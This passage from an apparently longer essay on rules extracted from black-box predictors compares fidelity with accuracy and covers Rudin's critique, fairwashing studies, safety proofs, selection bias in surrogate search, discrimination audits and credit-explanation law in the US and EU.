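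| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate's lower score is expected, because least squares finds the linear formula with the lowest error on its own data, and no linear surrogate can predict costs better on those data. The 0.11 gap is harder to explain. If both formulas were the best fits for the same people, a gap that large would mean that a linear formula could predict most of the network's own errors, and that correcting them would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. It seems likelier that the fitting stopped short of the best surrogate, or that fitting and scoring used different people. The 0.67 is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a faithful surrogate usually loses.

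Fitting rules to a network can also improve prediction. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four of Craven and Shavlik's datasets, perhaps partly because TREPAN could use the network to label extra examples. Someone who wants a readable predictor should probably fit one set of rules to the network and another directly to the training data, then keep whichever is more accurate on new cases. Bonasera and Carrizosa note that earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles compares methods by predictive performance and neglects fidelity. This comparison is reasonable if the rules will make the predictions, but it gives little support for presenting them as explanations of the ensemble.

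### Rudin's case against approximate explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation without perfect fidelity is not good enough when a decision can seriously harm someone. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original, so an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust the explanation or the model. Rudin would instead use a model that people can read.

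A rule list can match a model exactly and still be too long for a reader to use. NN2Rules produced a rule list that matches a small network on every possible input, but the list for the Adult data has 12,802 rules. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too strong, though her argument works for explanations that are much shorter than the model they describe.

The 90% argument also needs qualifying, because a bank can run both the rules and the predictor on an applicant's form and see whether they agree. Finding out whether they agree for the same reason is much harder, and Rudin's criminal justice example concerns this problem. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal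 history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The last step in the argument is that a readable model is usually available. Rudin reports that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is good evidence against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable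 model exists, or at least requiring organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Doctors' explanations of their own judgements often don't match how they reached them, yet colleagues rely on those explanations anyway. The paper cites a 2024 study in which highlighting the influential parts of chest X-rays made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the black box alone. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in its input.

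They also cite less encouraging experiments. In some, explanations made teams perform worse or made people more likely to accept the machine's answer. In one, explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones. The benefit therefore has to be measured with the people who will use the explanations, and measuring fidelity is no substitute. The X-ray result also concerns highlighted images, not rules.

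*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that an interpretable model is an approximation too, because it simplifies the world just as an extracted rule set simplifies a predictor. This is true, but it doesn't quite answer Rudin. Either a readable model or a black box may be wrong about the world, but an explanation of the black box may also be wrong about how the black box works. When a readable model makes the decisions itself, people can see exactly how it reached them.

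*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) offers the more practical reply that some predictors are already in use, or belong to someone else, and can only be explained afterwards. Rudin's proposals would do little for an outside auditor who has to examine such a system today. The useful question in these cases is what the explanation has to get right.

### Uses and the inputs that matter to them

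The uses of a rule set differ mainly in what has to agree and on which inputs.

| Use of the rules | What has to agree | Inputs that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the predictor | rules and true outcomes | cases the rules will decide |
| Explain one decision | rules and predictor, in answer and reasons | that case and changes to it |
| Prove the predictor safe | rules and predictor, within a fixed limit | every input the proof covers |
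| Search for the best option | rules and the option's real value | options the search selects |
| Audit for discrimination | rules and predictor | each group separately |
| Learn about the world | predictor and the process behind the data | new observations or experiments |

Average fidelity alone settles none of these, and neither would a fixed set of cut-offs like the four-part standard of Biloš and colleagues.

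### Replacing a predictor

Fidelity still matters when rules replace a predictor, because accuracy can fall by no more than the share of cases on which the two disagree. This limit helps when true labels arrive late, as they do for loans. But using it requires a current estimate of the predictor's accuracy, which may not hold for new kinds of cases.

Eshbaugh's second experiment on real data used California house prices, with training restricted to the middle 80% of the data by income. Eshbaugh tested a network and its linear surrogate on that range and on the incomes below and above it.

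| Income range | Surrogate's R² against the network | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate had the same fidelity in the middle range as at the top, but it predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle range and somewhat better at the top. The network had learned a pattern that did not hold for high incomes, and this affected the surrogate's simpler formula less. Only a comparison with real prices from the top range could have shown this.

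### Explaining one decision

A rule used to explain a refusal should at least lead to a refusal itself. Checking this takes one run each of the rule and the model, but passing the check means very little. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a program that searches for innocent-looking explanations of unfair decisions.

A random forest trained to predict high incomes from census data gave 2,634 women an unfavourable answer in neighbourhoods where men and women got favourable answers at clearly different rates. Each woman's neighbourhood was the tenth of the people under study most similar to her. For every one of these women, a program found a short rule list that gave her the same answer as the forest but gave favourable answers to men and women in her neighbourhood at equal rates. Each list had perfect fidelity on the decision it explained but would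 have hidden the forest's different treatment of men and women in her neighbourhood.

A better test would also measure agreement on the neighbours. These rule lists could not agree with the forest on all of them without reproducing its unequal rates. The test would then change the inputs that the rule mentions and check that the predictor's answer changes as the rule implies. The bank's rules would fail this test for applicant D, because the neuron still refuses D if D only just meets the rules' conditions.

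### Proving that a predictor is safe

People can prove properties of a short rule set that would be hard to prove about a large network. Such a proof carries over to the network only if the network and the rules agree closely on every input the proof covers. Suppose a network sets the speed of a warehouse robot, the safe limit is 2.0 metres per second, and the extracted rules provably never exceed 1.6. If the network's speed never differs from the rules' speed by more than 0.3, the network never exceeds 1.9 and stays under the limit.

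An average difference of 0.02 guarantees far less than a maximum of 0.3, even though the number is smaller. With that average, the difference could still reach 0.4, enough to break the limit, on up to 5% of inputs (0.02/0.4). A worst-case limit requires a proof about the network itself, such as the bounds that Wei and colleagues calculate.

For yes-or-no outputs, agreement in one direction may be enough. If the only dangerous output is "go", the rules must output "go" whenever the network does. Then, if the rules never output "go" in a dangerous situation, neither does the network. The rules can still output "go" in safe situations where the network doesn't.

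The other option is to let the rules make the decisions. Bastani and colleagues verified VIPER's decision trees, and when a verified tree controls the system, the proof applies no matter how closely the tree matches the network. Their Pong tree could fail where the network did not, which shows the risk of transferring conclusions between the two models.

### Searching for the best option

Searching for the highest-scoring option tends to select options that the surrogate overrates. Suppose a surrogate scores 1,000 designs whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. It scores 999 of them exactly right but gives a score of 101 to the worst design, whose true value is 0. Its R² is about 0.99, but anyone who picks the top-scoring design gets the worst one.

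Small random errors have a similar effect. If 1,000 designs are equally good and the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the design with the highest score is overrated by about 16 points on average. With ten designs, it is overrated by about 8 points.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied this problem in design work, where surrogates predict the results of expensive experiments. They proved that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still lead to the worst possible choice. They also fitted 432 surrogates on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every option. The surrogates were ordinary regression models rather than extracted rules, but the effect of selection doesn't depend on a surrogate's form.

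Two surrogates with the same design overrated almost the same share of randomly chosen options, 24.7% and 25.2%. When each picked the option it rated highest out of 1,000, one never chose a badly overrated option and the other always did.

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing the options that a search selects. Each round draws a fresh pool, uses the surrogate to pick a winner, and measures the winner's true value. If about 300 rounds pass without a failure, the 3/n limit gives 95% confidence that the winner is badly overrated at most 1% of the time. For pools of 100, an audit of randomly chosen options would need about 100 times as many measurements to give the same guarantee, because the search could pick a bad option whenever the pool contains one.

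Another audit checks how often a fresh option beats the winner by a clear margin. With 120 rounds, its rank correlation with the value lost by trusting the surrogate was between 0.80 and 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for R².

The same problem can affect loan applicants. Someone who searches the bank's extracted rules for the smallest change that would get them approved will land just inside a threshold, where small errors in the rules matter most. The bank should run the predictor on the suggested change before recommending it.

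### Auditing for discrimination

Rules can match a predictor's decisions for nearly everyone and still misrepresent how it treats a small group. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from a minority, and the rules match all of the predictor's decisions except that they approve 20 minority applicants it rejects. The rules then have 98% fidelity overall but only 80% for minority applicants.

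| Group | Applicants | Approved by predictor | Approved by rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 540 (60%) | 540 (60%) | 100% |
| Minority | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 (60%) | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 600 (60%) | 98% |

Overall fidelity is 98%, and a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates has vanished. Measuring fidelity within each group limits how much the rules can hide:

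error in the gap ≤ (1 − fidelity in group A) + (1 − fidelity in group B)

This standard is demanding because even if fidelity is 95% in both groups, the rules could misstate the gap between them by as much as ten points.

Aïvodji and colleagues looked for rule lists like this on real data. Their program minimises a weighted sum of disagreement with the predictor, the gap between groups, and the number of rules. On the census data, the random forest had a gap of 13 points between men and women, and the program found a rule list with a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. In a separate ranking of features by importance, gender was second for the forest and last for the rules. On data about reoffending, the program cut a racial gap from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%.

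In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that testing such rules on people the company hadn't seen mostly fails to expose them. They tried rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression on four datasets with four measures of unfairness. Fidelity and unfairness were similar on new people. Logistic surrogates that were at least 50% less unfair than the predictor still had fidelities above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. The credit result is less impressive because those predictors had unfairness gaps of at most four points to begin with. One surrogate that matched a neural network 95% of the time also matched three other kinds of predictor 93% to 95% of the time, so even replacing the predictor might not expose it.

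An auditor can instead calculate the range of unfairness among all surrogates of a given form that reach a given fidelity. If the range is wide, the auditor can learn little from the company's chosen surrogate about how its predictor treats each group. Aïvodji and colleagues found a wider range on the census data than on the reoffending data, which fits their finding that unfairness was easier to hide on the census data.

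Surrogates can also misestimate a gap between groups when nobody is trying to hide it. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a toxic-comment classifier that they had deliberately biased. They measured how often the classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one for each group, and the audit had to estimate the difference between groups. The surrogate's scores matched the classifier's well after a few hundred queries, but its estimate of the difference became reliable only after about 500 to 750. The estimate often had the right direction earlier.

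Their own method looks for two surrogates instead of relying on one. Both fit the classifier's known scores, but one has the largest possible group difference and the other the smallest. The method then queries the comments on which the two disagree most. It got within 0.02 of the true difference after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling from each group. When they audited GPT-4.1-mini's guesses about people's occupations, the advantage was smaller, at 340 queries against 1,748.

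An auditor with unlimited access to a predictor can measure its approval gap directly, without a surrogate. Extracted rules are more useful for finding which conditions produce the gap, and the auditor can then test those conditions on the predictor.

### Learning about the world

Scientists sometimes explain a predictor to learn about whatever it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect fidelity can't justify this inference. The predictor's outputs may match what happens in the world, and the explanation may match the predictor, but the predictor may still reach its outputs by a different process from the one that produces the real outcomes.

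Suppose a model predicts loan repayment from pension contributions, and a rule set describes the model exactly. Both could be right about every borrower even if enrolling someone in a pension did nothing to help them repay, because a steady job could cause both the contributions and the repayment. Testing whether enrolment helps would require enrolling people and seeing what happens, or other evidence about why borrowers default.

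Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but only alongside existing theory or further tests. Many such hypotheses may fail. For example, GPT-6 Astra listed unexpected relationships from Liu and Yang's stroke models, and most of them failed.

### What the law asks for

US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. *Circular 2022-03* (2022), guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, quotes the main requirement in Regulation B. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Bureau can withdraw a circular without changing the regulation, so the regulation and its official interpretation are the better guide to what lenders must do.

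In the version online in August 2026, the CFPB's official interpretation says that the reasons a lender gives an applicant must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

These requirements concern the factors behind an individual decision, which a fidelity score doesn't measure. The bank's pension rule had 100% fidelity to a predictor that never considered pensions, so giving "no company pension" as the reason for a refusal would seem to violate them. A rule with the right factors and a slightly wrong threshold might satisfy them.

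European law requires more information about the procedure. In case C-203/22, described in the EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. People can ask for an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

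The words "actually applied" suggest that a surrogate isn't enough if it produces the same outputs by a different method. But the court doesn't require a company to hand over the full model. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawyer's summary, says the company must explain the procedure but need not disclose the algorithm, with closed proceedings where trade secrets prevent an open explanation.

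Neither the US wording nor the European passage sets a minimum fidelity, so a bank can't show that it complies by reporting 95% fidelity. Both allow an explanation to be incomplete, as long as it is true of the decision. A lender may therefore do better to derive its reasons from the predictor than from a rule set that imitates it. Applicant C scored 1.0 points less than applicant A, whom the bank approved. Income and debt account for 0.4 points each and years in the job for 0.2, so the bank could truthfully give income and debt as the main reasons for refusing C. The extracted rules would have approved C, so the bank could not derive a reason for the refusal from them.
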